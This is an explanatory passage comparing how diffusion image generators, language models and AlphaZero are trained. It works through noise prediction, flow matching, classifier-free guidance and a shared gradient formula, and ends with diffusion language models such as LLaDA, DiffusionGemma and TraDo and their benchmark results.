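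In the original description, noise builds up over many small steps. If each step keeps 99 per cent of the picture's variance, then after 100 steps *a* is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The formula gives the same result in one calculation, so the training program can add any level of noise without going through the earlier steps.

Take a pixel with x₀ = 0.8, and let *a* be 0.25 and ε be −0.4. Then

x_t = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4) = 0.40 − 0.35 ≈ 0.05

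The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and predicts ε for every pixel. The loss is the squared error, (ε − predicted ε)², averaged over the picture. If the network predicts −0.3 for this pixel, the error is 0.1 and the squared error is 0.01.

Predicting the noise also predicts the clean pixel, because one can rearrange the formula to solve for x₀. Putting in the true noise of −0.4 recovers the original value of 0.8. The network's prediction of −0.3 gives about 0.63, which is too dark but much closer than the noisy pixel's 0.05.

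To judge how much of a pixel is noise, the network uses the rest of the picture and the knowledge of pictures stored in its weights, because the pixel alone doesn't provide enough information. If the surrounding pixels look like clear sky, for example, a single dark one among them is probably noise. To make good predictions at every noise level, the network has to learn both fine textures and how whole scenes usually fit together.

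### From noise to a picture

To generate a picture, the program starts with random noise in every pixel. The network predicts the clean picture, and the program takes a small step towards that prediction, then repeats the process. The steps are small because the first prediction is a blur. Almost any picture could lie behind pure noise, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the possibilities. As the picture becomes clearer, fewer possibilities remain and the predictions become sharper.

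The pixel from the example can show one step. The program has x_t = 0.05, predicted noise of −0.3 and an estimated clean value of 0.63. To move to a slightly lower noise level, with *a* at 0.36, it mixes these two estimates again:

0.6 × 0.63 + 0.8 × (−0.3) ≈ 0.14

It does this for all the pixels, runs the network on the new picture, and continues until no noise is left. Some methods also add a little fresh noise after every step. Without it, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. A language model makes a random choice at every token and can't go back to change a token it has written, while an image generator adjusts the whole picture at every step.

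Many newer image generators predict something slightly different. In flow matching, the program mixes picture and noise along a straight line:

x_σ = (1 − σ) · x₀ + σ · ε

The number σ runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, and the network predicts ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes this as the training method of all the image generators it considers. For the same pixel, with value 0.8 and noise −0.4, the mixed value at σ = 0.5 is 0.2 and the correct direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. To go from σ = 0.5 to 0.4, the program subtracts a tenth of that direction, which gives 0.32, exactly the mixture at σ = 0.4. *S1-Omni-Image* (2026) starts from the weights of Alibaba's open image generator Qwen-Image and trains them further with this loss, but with the direction pointing from noise to picture.

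Generating an image in many steps is slow, so developers try to use fewer. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Alibaba's next image generator. The first needs 40 steps, and the team trained the second to imitate the first's results in four runs of the network. The team judges the pictures comparable in quality.

### Following a prompt

An image generator learns from captions which visual features go with which words. During training, the network receives each noisy picture with its caption, which helps it predict the noise. If the caption mentions a red bicycle, a faint reddish patch is more likely to be part of the picture.

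The caption usually goes first through a text encoder, a language model that turns it into vectors. Early systems used small encoders. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a full language model that can also process images, and keeps Qwen3-VL's weights fixed while the image network trains. In systems of this design, the text vectors and the pieces of the noisy picture go through attention together, using the formula above, so each piece of the picture can use information from the words and from other pieces.

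This alone tends to follow prompts too loosely, and most systems strengthen the effect with classifier-free guidance. Alibaba's team removed the prompt from a tenth of the training examples, so the network also learned to predict without one. When generating, the program can then run the network twice at every step and exaggerate the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

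If the network predicts noise of −0.2 for a pixel without the prompt and −0.3 with it, and w is 4, the guided prediction is −0.6. A larger w makes pictures match the prompt more closely, but it also makes them less varied and, beyond a point, unnatural.

People also write short, vague prompts, while the training captions are long and detailed. Qwen-Image-2.0 therefore uses another language model, with 9 billion weights, to expand the user's request before the image network starts. To train it, the team had detailed descriptions shortened to something a user might type, then taught the model to turn the short versions back into the long ones. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* describes how to train the text encoder to supply the extra detail, so that the additional model isn't needed. Either way, a modern image generator of this type depends on a language model to interpret the request.

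### Working on compressed pictures

A picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains more than three million numbers, and much of that is fine detail that hardly affects what the picture shows. Stable Diffusion and most later systems therefore add and remove noise in a compressed version of the picture. A separate network, called a variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress pictures and restore them. The diffusion network trains only on the compressed versions, and the VAE turns its finished result into pixels.

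In Qwen-Image-2.0, the VAE replaces each square of 16 × 16 pixels, which contains 768 numbers, with 64 numbers. This cuts the amount of data by a factor of 12 and turns a 1024 × 1024 picture into a grid of 64 × 64 positions. The original Qwen-Image used squares of 8 × 8 pixels with 16 numbers each, which gives the same total spread over four times as many positions. The newer model's coarser grid makes the diffusion network faster to train.

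Compression loses some information, and the diffusion network cannot restore what the VAE cannot represent. The team measured how accurately each VAE restored pictures it had compressed. On ordinary photographs, the new VAE matched the old one at 33.4 decibels (higher is better). On pictures full of small text, it scored 32.8 decibels to the old one's 36.6, which means more than twice the squared error. Alibaba accepted this loss to gain speed, and the new VAE still beat the others in its comparison that compress as strongly.

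### From convolutional networks to transformers

The first diffusion image generators used a convolutional network called a U-Net. A convolution applies the same small set of weights, covering perhaps 3 × 3 pixels, at every position in the picture, so each output depends only on a pixel and its closest neighbours. This suits pictures because nearby pixels usually belong together and an edge looks the same wherever it occurs. To connect distant parts of the picture, the U-Net shrinks it in stages and then enlarges it again. AlphaZero's ResNet was also a convolutional network, applied to the squares of a board instead of pixels.

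*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes how the diffusion transformer replaced the U-Net. A diffusion transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats each one as a token. Every patch can draw on every other from the first layer, and the network needs no mask because it works on the whole picture at once. Stable Diffusion 3 then put text and image tokens through attention together, and Qwen-Image, FLUX.1 and many other systems later did the same. The transformer has less built-in knowledge about pictures than a U-Net, so it has to learn more from data, but developers now have a great deal of data.

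Qwen-Image-2.0 was pretrained for 700,000 steps on small pictures, with 16,000 to 32,000 pictures per step. It then trained for 250,000 steps on larger pictures and 10,000 steps on a small, carefully chosen set, followed by training on rewards that reflect human preferences.

### How image generators of 2026 are built

Several leading image generators are diffusion transformers of the type described so far. One of the best is Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, which the *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes as a diffusion model with a flow-matching loss. In August it ranked second on Arena, a site where users vote between pictures without knowing which system made them, according to Microsoft's announcement *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

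In *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the company HiDream.ai kept diffusion but removed the separate VAE and text encoder. It argues that a VAE throws away fine detail and that a separate text encoder never learns to work properly with the image network. Its system puts words and patches of noisy pixels into a single transformer, which predicts the clean patches. The smaller version, with 8 billion weights, started from the trained weights of Qwen3-VL, so a language model learned to remove noise from pictures. HiDream.ai found that this version matched or beat the original Qwen-Image, which has 27 billion weights. The result shows that the simpler design can compete, but the design may not be the reason, because the two systems also had different training data.

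Other image generators don't use diffusion. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that GPT-4o's image generation was autoregressive, unlike its earlier DALL·E models. NVIDIA has published a recent example in full. Its tokenizer replaces each square of 16 × 16 pixels with one of 196,560 codes, so a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel picture becomes a sequence of 4,096 tokens. NVIDIA continued training one of its language models, Nemotron 3 Nano, on sequences of text and image tokens. The resulting model predicts image tokens one at a time, as it would predict words, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

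This image generator differs from a language model only in its output, so NVIDIA could also use GRPO unchanged. For each prompt, the model made 32 pictures, and another AI model scored each one on how well it matched the prompt and how good it looked. The reward was 0.7 times the first score plus 0.3 times the second. The team discarded any group of pictures with nearly equal scores, for the reason given earlier. The image generator can also be used with a harness, in this case software in which other models plan the picture and choose the best of several attempts. Adding the harness raised the same generator's score on one test of following prompts from 31.7 to 52.6.

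Some image generators combine autoregression with diffusion. Z.ai's GLM-Image, which DeepLearning.AI describes in *Refining Words in Pictures*, uses an autoregressive transformer with 9 billion weights to lay out the picture and a diffusion model with 7 billion to fill in the detail. *Qwen-Image-HD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Qwen-Image-2.0 to make very large pictures one tile at a time, in order. The network generates each tile by diffusion, and takes as input the tiles above and to the left along with a small copy of the picture so far.

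The designs of some of the most popular systems are not public. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data and safety tests but not the network, and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released a successor by November. One of OpenAI's sample pictures for GPT-4o's image generation shows a whiteboard diagram leading from tokens through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels. A similar guess in Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is that GPT-4o produces a rough version token by token and a diffusion model finishes it. Neither source establishes how GPT-4o's image generation works, let alone how its successors work. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes it as based on the language model Gemini 3 Flash and measures its pictures in tokens, which fits an autoregressive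 design but could also fit one that combines autoregression with diffusion.

No design for image generators has clearly won. At one point in 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* had OpenAI's GPT Image 2 in first place, a later version of HiDream's diffusion model in third and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in fourth. The gap between first and third corresponded to the first-place model winning about 60 per cent of the votes between them. Knowing that a system generates images is therefore no longer enough to tell how it learns. The comparison below covers only diffusion image generators.

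### The three kinds of system side by side

All three kinds of system can use more computation to get a better result. AlphaZero can search for longer. A language model does a similar amount of work for each token, so it usually uses more computation by writing more, for example by reasoning through a problem before it answers. An image generator can take more denoising steps, although the gain from adding steps eventually becomes small.

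Since the weights stay fixed during use, the last row of the table lists only temporary changes.

| | Game-playing agent (AlphaZero) | Language model | Diffusion image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A board position | The text so far, as tokens | A noisy picture, its noise level and a prompt |
| Output | A probability for every move and a predicted result | A probability for every possible next token | The noise in the picture, or the direction between picture and noise |
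| Network | Convolutional (ResNet) | Transformer with a mask | Convolutional (U-Net) at first, now usually a transformer without a mask |
| Source of training targets | Its own searches and the results of its own games | Mostly human-made text, then human preferences and automatic checks of its answers | Mostly human-made pictures, and the noise that the training program adds to them |
| Main loss | (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a penalty on large weights | −log p for the correct token | Squared error in the predicted noise or direction |
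| Later training | None | Rewards, usually with a limit on drift | Often rewards, or training to use fewer steps |
| Computation at use | One network run for each new position in the search, with hundreds or more per move | One network run per token | One or two network runs per step, with about 4 to 40 steps |
| What changes after training | The search tree, until the game ends | The text in its input | The picture in progress |

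## Can the three learning methods be written as one?

The log-probabilities and squared errors in the table above look unrelated, yet one formula covers nearly all of the training described so far:

change in weights = step size × multiplier × slope of log p(target | input)

The slope is with respect to the network's weights. Each update makes a target more probable, or less probable if the multiplier is negative. The methods differ in the target and multiplier they use.

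### The same update for tokens and moves

Suppose a network scores three possible outputs, such as tokens or chess moves, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the scores is the target minus the probabilities. Training passes this difference back through the layers to adjust the weights.

| What happened | Target | Multiplier | Update to the scores |
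|---|---|---|---|
| In a training text, the second token came next | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) |
| The model chose the second token itself, and its answer earned a reward of −0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | (0.35, −0.4, 0.05) |
| AlphaZero's search gave the three moves 20, 70 and 10 per cent of its visits | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |

AlphaZero's row contains no reward because its move probabilities are trained on the results of the search. This part of its training is closer in form to language-model pretraining than GRPO is.

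Training on rewards is also a kind of imitation, because an agent can learn by copying its own attempts, with more weight on those that earned higher rewards. Eysenbach and Zhang assume that the average reward is positive and derive a lower bound on its logarithm. The bound depends on the policy and on the collection of attempts that the policy learns from. For a given policy, the best collection is its own attempts, each weighted in proportion to its reward. Imitating that collection gives the policy gradient, the standard update for learning from rewards.

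### Squared error as a log-probability

An image generator predicts numbers instead of choosing from a list, so it needs a different kind of probability. Suppose the correct value follows a bell curve around the network's prediction, with a standard deviation of 1. Then

log p(correct value) = −½ (correct value − prediction)² − 0.92

The constant 0.92 doesn't affect the slope, so lowering the squared error raises the log-probability. For the pixel in the previous section, the true noise was −0.4 and the network predicted −0.3. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the prediction is again the target minus the output, −0.4 − (−0.3) = −0.1. AlphaZero's squared error, (z − v)², fits the same formula.

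This makes the losses alike. But assuming the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, an image generator's loss is the log-probability of the noise at one noise level, not the log-probability of a picture.

### Diffusion as a bound on likelihood

A language model's token probabilities give the probability of a whole text. An image generator's probability for a picture is harder to compute, because many different series of noisy pictures can lead to the same clean one. Developers can instead compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never higher than the picture's true log-probability.

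Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed how the common diffusion losses relate to this bound. They describe the noise level by λ = log(a / (1 − a)), where *a* is the noise setting from the previous section, so a lower λ means more noise. Every loss they consider then has the form

loss = ½ ∫ w(λ) · (average squared error at λ) dλ

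The function *w* determines how much each noise level counts in the loss. If *w* is 1 everywhere, lowering the loss raises the bound by the same amount. Developers usually choose another *w* because it gives better-looking pictures.

Kingma and Gao proved that if *w* never falls as the noise increases, the loss is still a bound on likelihood, but the likelihood is that of pictures that already contain some noise. Their proof rewrites the loss as a weighted average of bounds, one for each noise level, with each bound weighted in proportion to how fast *w* rises at that level. If *w* falls at some noise level, the bound there gets a negative weight, and the loss is no longer an average of bounds.

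Flow matching meets the condition when training draws noise levels evenly. Its *w* is e^(−λ/2), which rises from 0.37 at λ = 2 to 1 at λ = 0 and 2.72 at λ = −2. Noise prediction with the popular cosine schedule does not meet it, because its *w* rises from 0.65 to 1 and then falls back to 0.65 at the same three points. Training on some noise levels more often than others also changes *w*, so a flow matching system may still fail the condition.

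Meeting the condition doesn't seem to harm the pictures. When Kingma and Gao replaced the usual noise-prediction weighting with one that never falls, the FID on 64 × 64 pixel images improved from 1.85 to 1.68. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

### Masked diffusion as writing in any order

For text, autoregressive and diffusion training have an exact connection. A masked diffusion language model learns from texts in which a program has replaced some tokens with blanks. To compute the standard loss, which Ma and colleagues describe, the program picks a rate *t* at random between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token with probability *t*. It then adds up −log *p* for the correct tokens behind the blanks and divides the total by *t*.

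The table uses the example of such a model learning to predict "cat" in "The cat sat". It compares how much each situation counts in the loss, averaged over all values of *t*, with how often that situation would occur if someone wrote the three words in every possible order.

| Words visible when predicting "cat" | Share of the masked loss | Orders in which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2 of 6 |
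| "The" | 1/6 | 1 of 6 |
| "sat" | 1/6 | 1 of 6 |
| "The" and "sat" | 1/3 | 2 of 6 |

The shares match for every token in a text of any length. Masked diffusion therefore trains a model to write in a random order, while an ordinary language model learns only one of the possible orders, left to right.

The match assumes that the model fills one blank at a time. In practice, masked diffusion models save time by filling several blanks in one pass, each independently of the others. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", this can produce "New Angeles". The result also covers only models that start from blanks and keep each token once it is filled in. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens and revises them, so it doesn't write in any single order.

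### Image diffusion as autoregression from coarse to fine

Sander Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed a similar connection for pictures in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024). He treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as edges and the texture of grass.

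In photographs, the strength (power) of a pattern falls steeply as its frequency rises, roughly in proportion to 1 / frequency². Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so a little noise hides only the finest patterns, and more noise hides coarser ones too. With flow matching at noise level σ, a pattern stands out from the noise only if

power > (σ / (1 − σ))²

The limit is 81 at σ = 0.9 and 1 at σ = 0.5. If power follows the 1 / frequency² rule, lowering σ from 0.9 to 0.5 reveals patterns up to nine times finer. An image generator that removes noise step by step therefore predicts finer patterns from coarser ones, as a language model predicts later tokens from earlier ones.

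Dieleman calls this approximate autoregression, and the approximation is loose. The rule for power holds on average across many pictures, not for each one. Neither picture nor noise clearly dominates across a wide range of frequencies, so a step has no sharply defined next item to predict. The argument doesn't apply to text, and it fails for sound waves, whose strength peaks in the middle of the frequency range, unless a program first turns the sound into a picture called a spectrogram.

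Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tested whether diffusion needs this order. They trained networks to remove noise shaped to hide all frequencies at the same rate, so the networks had to generate coarse and fine patterns together.

Falck and colleagues conclude that the method performs on a par with standard diffusion, but their results depend on the noise schedule. They compared the methods on two schedules, matching the average noise level at each step. These are the FID scores with 1,000 steps:

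| Pictures | First schedule: standard | First schedule: equal noise | Second schedule: standard | Second schedule: equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, 32 × 32 | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| Churches, 128 × 128 | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Equal noise did at least as well as standard diffusion with the first schedule but clearly worse on faces and churches with the second. It also produced more realistic fine detail. A simple classifier using only high frequencies could tell standard diffusion's pictures from real ones about 64 per cent of the time, but only about 52 per cent of the time with equal noise, which is close to guessing.

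Diffusion can therefore work without going from coarse to fine, though these pictures were small and that order may help in larger systems. Dieleman's argument describes what usually happens when standard noise is added to ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show that diffusion is inherently autoregressive.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

An image generator can also count as an agent. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats each denoising step as a decision and trains the network with a policy gradient. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) sets out the correspondence:

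| Reinforcement learning | Image generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, the step number and the noisy picture |
| Action | The slightly cleaner picture that comes next |
| Policy | The probability of each possible next picture |
| Reward | 0 until the last step, then a score for the finished picture |

The update adds up the slopes of log *p* at all the steps and multiplies the total by the final score, just as GRPO applies one score to every token of an answer.

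This only works if the steps involve chance. If each noisy picture led to exactly one next picture, there would be no alternatives to make more or less likely. The program therefore adds fresh noise at each step. Suppose it computes an average next value of 0.14 for a pixel, and the added noise changes this to 0.19. Training then moves the average towards 0.19 if the finished picture scores well, and away from it if the picture scores badly.

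The method uses a lot of memory because the program has to store the network's calculations for every step it trains on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers could train on only two steps of the process.

Some later methods don't follow the steps. They score a picture the model has finished, add noise to it again, and train the model with the flow-matching loss from the previous section multiplied by the picture's advantage. This looks like ordinary image training with an extra multiplier, while the step-by-step methods look like GRPO.

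*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that both approaches come from the same objective, reward minus a penalty for drift. It treats denoising as a continuous path of infinitely many tiny steps. Such a path has no ordinary probability that a program could calculate. But if two models add the same amount of noise at each moment, there is an exact formula for how many times more likely one is than the other to follow a given path. The paper derives an update from this ratio.

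The step-by-step methods estimate that update from the random noise the program added along the way. The estimate is correct when averaged over many pictures, but single estimates vary widely because most of the noise has nothing to do with why a picture scored well. The other methods replace the random part with an estimate of how the expected score would change if the noisy picture changed slightly. This reduces the variation without changing the average. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, this change made the two approaches equally efficient.

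The derivation assumes that each update is small, so that the new model gives every path nearly the same probability as the old one. It also needs a particular noise schedule and some approximations to arrive at the existing methods. Under these assumptions, it joins two ways of training image generators on rewards. It also shows that image generators, unlike AlphaZero and autoregressive language models, can't calculate the log *p* in the shared formula directly.

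### Rewards as evidence

As the previous section described, reward training with a drift penalty ideally multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The pretrained model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as the evidence.

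Suppose three answers have prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, only the second earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The second answer's probability is multiplied by e², or 7.39, and rescaling gives 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. Without the penalty, the optimal probabilities would be 0, 1 and 0. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and argue that it is a problem even with a perfect reward, because people want a language model to produce varied text, not just the highest-scoring answer.

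On this account, reward training resembles pretraining because both bring the model's probabilities closer to a target distribution, but they measure closeness differently. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to something in the data, while reward training penalizes it for producing answers that are unlikely under the target. A model in reward training can therefore leave out some good answers with little penalty.

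The Bayesian result describes where training would end if it ran to completion and the network could represent the ideal probabilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats it as only suggestive of what happens in practice, where training with a drift penalty often gives much the same result as training without one and stopping once the model has drifted equally far. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their theory doesn't explain why the average reward in real training grows roughly with the square root of the drift. The Bayesian interpretation doesn't apply at all when developers use GRPO without a drift penalty.

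### Why a shared formula doesn't make a family

Logistic regression fits the formula too. Statisticians have used it since the mid-twentieth century to predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone will repay a loan. It multiplies facts about the borrower by adjustable weights, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. If the model gives a 30 per cent chance of repayment and the borrower repays, the update to the score is the target minus the output, or 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

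A family based on the formula would therefore include the loan software that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted people to stop confusing with chatbots. The formula excludes some programs, such as Deep Blue with its hand-designed scoring function, but it covers so much of statistics that belonging to this family means little. It also doesn't show that these systems are distinct from general intelligence, because a general intelligence could learn by updates of the same form.

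The formula covers so many methods because it accepts any target and any multiplier. Much of the difference between the learning methods is in how they obtain these two values.

| Training | Target | Where the target comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | The next token | A person wrote it | 1 |
| Diffusion pretraining | The noise in a picture | The program added it to a picture, usually one that a person made | Depends on the noise level |
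| AlphaZero's move probabilities | Shares of the search's visits | A search that the network guided | 1 |
| Reward training for language models or image generators | The tokens or steps the model chose | The model itself | The advantage |

The source of the targets affects how training develops. The correct next token in a text stays the same however good the model becomes, but AlphaZero's targets improve as its network does. A later section discusses how much this difference between human data and an agent's own experience matters.

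The formula also leaves out exploration, or trying actions to find out what they lead to. Suppose the second of three outputs earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The network produces that output 20 per cent of the time, so the average update is (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02), a fifth of the update it would get from a text that contained the right answer. If the output's probability were one in a million, the network would need about a million attempts, on average, to produce it once, whereas a single example in a training text would start raising its probability immediately.

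When the reward comes only at the end, as with a win, the formula allows any multiplier for each move but also gives no way to work out which moves deserve the credit. Each method needs its own solution, such as GRPO's averaging over many attempts or AlphaZero's search.

The connections can also be read in either direction. Eysenbach and Zhang use this kind of mathematics to present generative models as reinforcement-learning agents. Korbak and colleagues conclude from their result that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, and they prefer to describe fine-tuning as inference. Both descriptions can be correct, so proving that two methods are equivalent doesn't show which kind of system is more basic.

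### Is it all function approximation?

Some people describe deep learning even more simply, as function approximation. A function turns an input into an output, and training fits a network's function to examples. They argue that words such as "learning" and "reward" encourage people to imagine an animal being trained, when developers are fitting a very flexible curve.

The networks in all three kinds of system fit this description, although AlphaZero also relies on a search that people programmed. The idea is easiest to see in DQN. It adapted Q-learning, an older method that kept action-values in a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. A table is useless for a state that has never come up, so DQN replaced it with a network that could estimate values for new states from similar ones.

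The function-approximation view helps correct the common mistake of assuming that a network must adopt its training loss as a goal. A straight line fitted by least squares, for example, doesn't try to minimize squared error. But a line is too simple to try to do anything, while a large enough network could contain a procedure that searches for good outcomes. Defenders of the view generally accept this possibility.

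Critics reply that the description leaves out how a network computes its function. One network might choose chess moves by recognizing familiar patterns, while another looks several moves ahead inside its layers. They could agree on every position in the training data and still play differently elsewhere, because many functions can fit the same examples equally well. Existing theories predict some aspects of training, such as which settings will suit a larger network, but none reliably predicts which of those functions a large network will learn.

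The description also suggests a fixed set of examples, which suits pretraining better than it suits AlphaZero, whose examples changed as its play improved.

The most serious objection to calling these systems "only" function approximators is that the concept of a function is so general. A person's behaviour is also a function, from everything they have experienced to what they do next. If general intelligence can be described in the same way, the description gives no reason to think that it differs in kind from these systems.

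## Do the boundaries between the three still hold?

Developers have spent several years moving parts from one kind of system to another. They have used diffusion to generate text, transformers to play chess and generated video to train agents. These hybrids test whether the three belong to one family, because if a system keeps its abilities after a supposedly defining feature changes, that feature was only an engineering choice.

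### Writing text by diffusion

For years every strong language model wrote from left to right, so nobody could tell whether the models' abilities depended on writing in that order. Nie, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) with LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights. Starting from random weights, they trained a transformer to fill in blanks, first in 2.3 trillion tokens of text and then in the replies to 4.5 million example prompts.

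LLaDA scored 65.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size, scored 65.4 after training on 15 trillion tokens. LLaDA scored lower than Llama on a set of harder reasoning tasks, 49.8 to 57.6. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B beat both models on both tests.

These companies used different training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of diffusion. To control for this, the team trained autoregressive models on LLaDA's data. With the same amount of computation, the two kinds of model did about equally well overall on six tests. Nie and colleagues conclude that abilities such as following instructions come from learning the probabilities of text in general, not from the left-to-right order. They had the computing resources for only one training run at the largest size, but the result would be hard to explain if the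 order were essential.

LLaDA also avoided a known weakness of autoregressive models, which can often supply the next line of a poem but not the previous one. It did about equally well in both directions and beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line.

Later models were larger. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion weights in *LLaDA2.0*. Google DeepMind built Gemini Diffusion and Inception built the Mercury models, and both companies keep the weights private. In October 2026, Inception released Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. On Inception's tests, it matches or beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and it writes 1,068 tokens a second, four to eight times as fast. The previous version wrote 1,107 tokens a second, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*.

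Luna and Haiku are their makers' small, fast models, so Mercury 3 has caught up with autoregressive models in that class but not with the strongest ones. Speed is still valuable, especially for agents and coding tools, which call a model many times in a row (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*).

### A setting between the two methods

Most large diffusion language models now divide a text into blocks, write the blocks from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block. This approach ranges from ordinary autoregressive writing, with one token per block, to LLaDA's method, with the whole text in one block. The boundary between the two kinds of language model now depends on the block size, which developers usually set between 4 and 32 tokens.

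The choice affects how much computation training takes. An earlier study found that diffusion needs about 16 times as much computation as autoregression to predict text equally well, and researchers often cited this figure as a reason not to train diffusion language models from scratch. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check it in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The table shows how much computation each design needed, as a multiple of what an autoregressive model needed.

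| Tokens per block | Ordinary transformer | Transformer split into one part for finished text and one for the current block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Whole text | 12.8 | Not tested |

Part of the old figure came from how researchers had scored the models. They had used the ELBO, the bound on likelihood from the previous section, which for these models averages over random writing orders. In practice, a diffusion language model first fills in the token it is most confident about. When the team scored its whole-text models in that order, the multiple fell from 17.8 to 12.8 without retraining.

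The rest of the gap is real, and it shrinks as the blocks get smaller, which makes the model more autoregressive. These models were small by commercial standards, but the gap remained when the team tripled its largest training budget. Diffusion may have a compensating advantage when text is scarce. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) cites experiments in which diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones after repeated training on the same limited data.

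DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens and avoids most of the training computation by starting from Gemma 4's weights. On each pass, its network gives probabilities for the token at each of the 256 positions. The program keeps the least uncertain tokens, as long as their combined uncertainty stays under a small limit, and replaces all the others with new random tokens. It stops when two passes in a row give the same text and the network gives high probabilities to nearly all of it. Until then, any token in the block can change, but finished blocks stay as they are.

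The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* shows that this speed comes with lower test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the original Gemma 4 scores 82.3. DiffusionGemma scores 79.8 when it writes from left to right and 73.2 when it writes by diffusion. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores are 88.3, 84.2 and 69.1, in the same order. Diffusion produces 1,479 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 with a method that guesses several tokens ahead.

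Diffusion's speed advantage depends on how many requests the computer is handling. With one user, an autoregressive model spends most of its time reading weights from memory, leaving much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic unused. Diffusion uses that capacity to work on many tokens at once. At about 32 simultaneous requests, the autoregressive model also makes full use of the chip and begins to produce more text in total. A company could run the same weights as a diffusion model when demand is low and autoregressively when it is high.

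### Training diffusion language models on rewards

GRPO, the reward method described earlier, needs the probability of every token in an answer. This is simple for an autoregressive model, because each token depends on those before it. In a diffusion model, a token's probability depends on which other tokens were visible when the model filled it in. Early methods ignored this. They put random blanks into the finished answer and used the model's probabilities for the missing tokens, although those combinations of blanks had never occurred while the model was writing the answer.

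Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, replaced this with TraceRL, a method that records the order in which the model filled the blanks. If the model filled the first and third tokens together, and then the second and fourth, TraceRL computes the probabilities of the second and fourth with the first and third visible, as they were when the model made those choices. It then makes the choices more or less likely according to the answer's advantage, and limits the size of the change as GRPO does.

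The team applied TraceRL to SDAR, a diffusion language model that writes in blocks of four tokens, and called the result TraDo. These are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Type | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v2 (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoregressive | 51.9 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 74.0 | 8.2 | 26.9 |
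| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 38.3 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| SDAR 8B | Diffusion | 74.3 | 11.8 | 18.5 |
| TraDo 8B | Diffusion, with TraceRL | 78.5 | 13.3 | 25.9 |

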